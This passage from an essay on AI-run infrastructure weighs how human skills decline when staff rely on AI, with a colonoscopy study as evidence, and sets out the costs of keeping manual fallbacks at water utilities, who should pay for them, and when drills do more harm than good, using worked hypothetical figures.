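The fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, or 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), is unlikely to be due to chance. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations, so they had already learned to manage alone.

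Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Venet Osmani, who researches clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been busier. The third row of the table shows that doctors found adenomas less often with the AI than they had before its introduction, although such tools usually help. Perhaps the doctors' skill had dropped so far that the AI couldn't make up for it, but a heavier workload or a different mix of patients would explain both falls more simply. The study was observational, so it can't separate these causes.

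If the AI did cause the fall, lack of practice does not explain it well, because the doctors still did almost half of their examinations without the AI, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of cases. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to point something out. If so, occasional manual shifts in a control room would be less reassuring, because an operator who runs the pumps by hand on Mondays might still half expect the agent to raise the alarm.

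Finding polyps and operating pumps take different skills, so the effect on utility operators is probably a different size. A utility could measure it by timing how long its operators take to find a planted fault without the AI, before they start using it and every six months afterwards. Keeping their workload the same would avoid the main weakness of the Polish study.

### What a fallback costs

Staffing needs explain why utilities are reluctant to keep manual operation as a fallback. Suppose that running a water network by hand takes one person at each of six pumping stations, day and night. That is 6 × 168 = 1,008 hours a week, or about 25 people working 40 hours each. To cover holidays and sickness, the utility needs about 30. The costs in the table are invented.

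| Fallback | Cost a year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 30 spare staff, at $100,000 each | $3 million | They have little to do on a normal day |
| 30 staff from other jobs, who practise five days a year at $500 a day | $75,000 | Their usual work stops during an emergency |
| 30 spare staff shared among five utilities | $600,000 each | All five may need them on the same day |
| A simple second control system, costing $2 million over ten years plus $300,000 a year to run | $500,000 | It may no longer match the plant when needed |

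For a utility with 100,000 households, the cheapest option costs each household less than $1 a year and the most expensive costs $30. Training people from other jobs seems the best first step, particularly for a small utility. This arrangement might not last through months of isolation, because those people would still be needed to repair pipes and read meters.

Sharing staff works for burst mains, which rarely happen in five towns at once. It works badly for AI failures if all five utilities buy the same agent, because they could all need the staff at the same time. The regulator would have to know which supplier each utility uses before allowing them to share staff, and could require each pool to include utilities with different suppliers.

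Duplicate systems can cause faults of their own. Frank reports that in the same week as the Microsoft outage, the payroll and personnel service Workday restricted access to some of its systems because its disaster recovery environment had interfered with connections to the live databases. A second control system at a utility needs its own tests, and engineers have to be able to disconnect it without affecting the first.

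### Who should pay

RAND analysts make a general case for spending on resilience. They argue that it mostly protects profits in good futures but may decide whether an organisation survives in bad ones, where AI incidents spread through infrastructure. This gives a company some reason to spend, but it will still spend too little because most of the loss in an outage falls on its customers, as the earlier dispatcher example showed.

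Realitatea Financiară estimates that refunds could cost Microsoft about $800 million for a day without service. Even if every customer claimed one, refunds would cover only about a ninth of the estimated $7 billion in losses. Both figures are rough early estimates, but suppliers that refund only the subscription also have a weak incentive to prevent the rest of the damage. Insurance transfers the loss to someone else but does not restore the water supply.

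Customers get most of the benefit of the fallback, so it is fair for them to pay for much of it through their bills. To keep them from paying for a fallback that exists only on paper, a regulator could let the utility recover the money only after an inspector has watched staff run the network without AI. Where the state asks for more than ordinary customers need, such as months of supply for a military base, taxpayers should cover the difference.

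Suppliers should contribute too when many utilities rely on them, because each new customer adds to the number of utilities that could fail at once. A charge that rose with a supplier's market share could pay for shared drills and spare equipment. It would probably raise prices, and it might deter a good supplier but not a worse one. A regulator should first find out how concentrated the market is.

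### When manual service is worse

If the AI does the job better than humans, switching it off to practice the fallback puts people at risk. This is a more serious objection to fallbacks than their cost. For example, a hospital drill could delay a treatment that the AI would have scheduled in time.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a day without the AI causes 0.05 extra deaths on average if staff have practised, and 0.2 if they haven't. Suppose also that there is a 20 per cent chance each year of a real failure lasting five days, and that one day of drill a year is enough to keep staff in practice.

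expected deaths from the drill = 0.05

expected deaths prevented = 0.2 × 5 × (0.2 − 0.05) = 0.15

The yearly drill is expected to prevent three times as many deaths as it causes. A hospital that held one every month would do more harm than good, causing 0.6 expected deaths a year to prevent 0.15. Even a yearly drill would cause more deaths than it prevents if the chance of a real failure fell below about 7 per cent.

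Hospitals can make drills safer. In a drill, unlike in a real failure, the AI can stay on standby and take over again within minutes. Staff can start with one ward on a quiet day and rehearse the dangerous parts on a simulator. If these measures cut the risk to 0.01 deaths a day, even monthly drills would prevent slightly more deaths than they caused.

A fallback can be a different or reduced service instead of people doing the AI's job. If driverless cars turned out to be much safer than human drivers, a city that lost them would do better to run more buses than to hand the cars to people who hadn't driven for years. A hospital could postpone routine operations and keep its staff for emergencies instead of trying to keep to the AI's timetable by hand.

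This choice will come up more often as AI improves. Drills are useful only while practice improves operators' performance, which in the example means while 0.05 stays well below 0.2. If a grid became so complicated that trained operators did no better than untrained ones, a manual drill would put customers at risk without any benefit, and the money would be better spent on a simpler automatic system that could keep essential supplies running.
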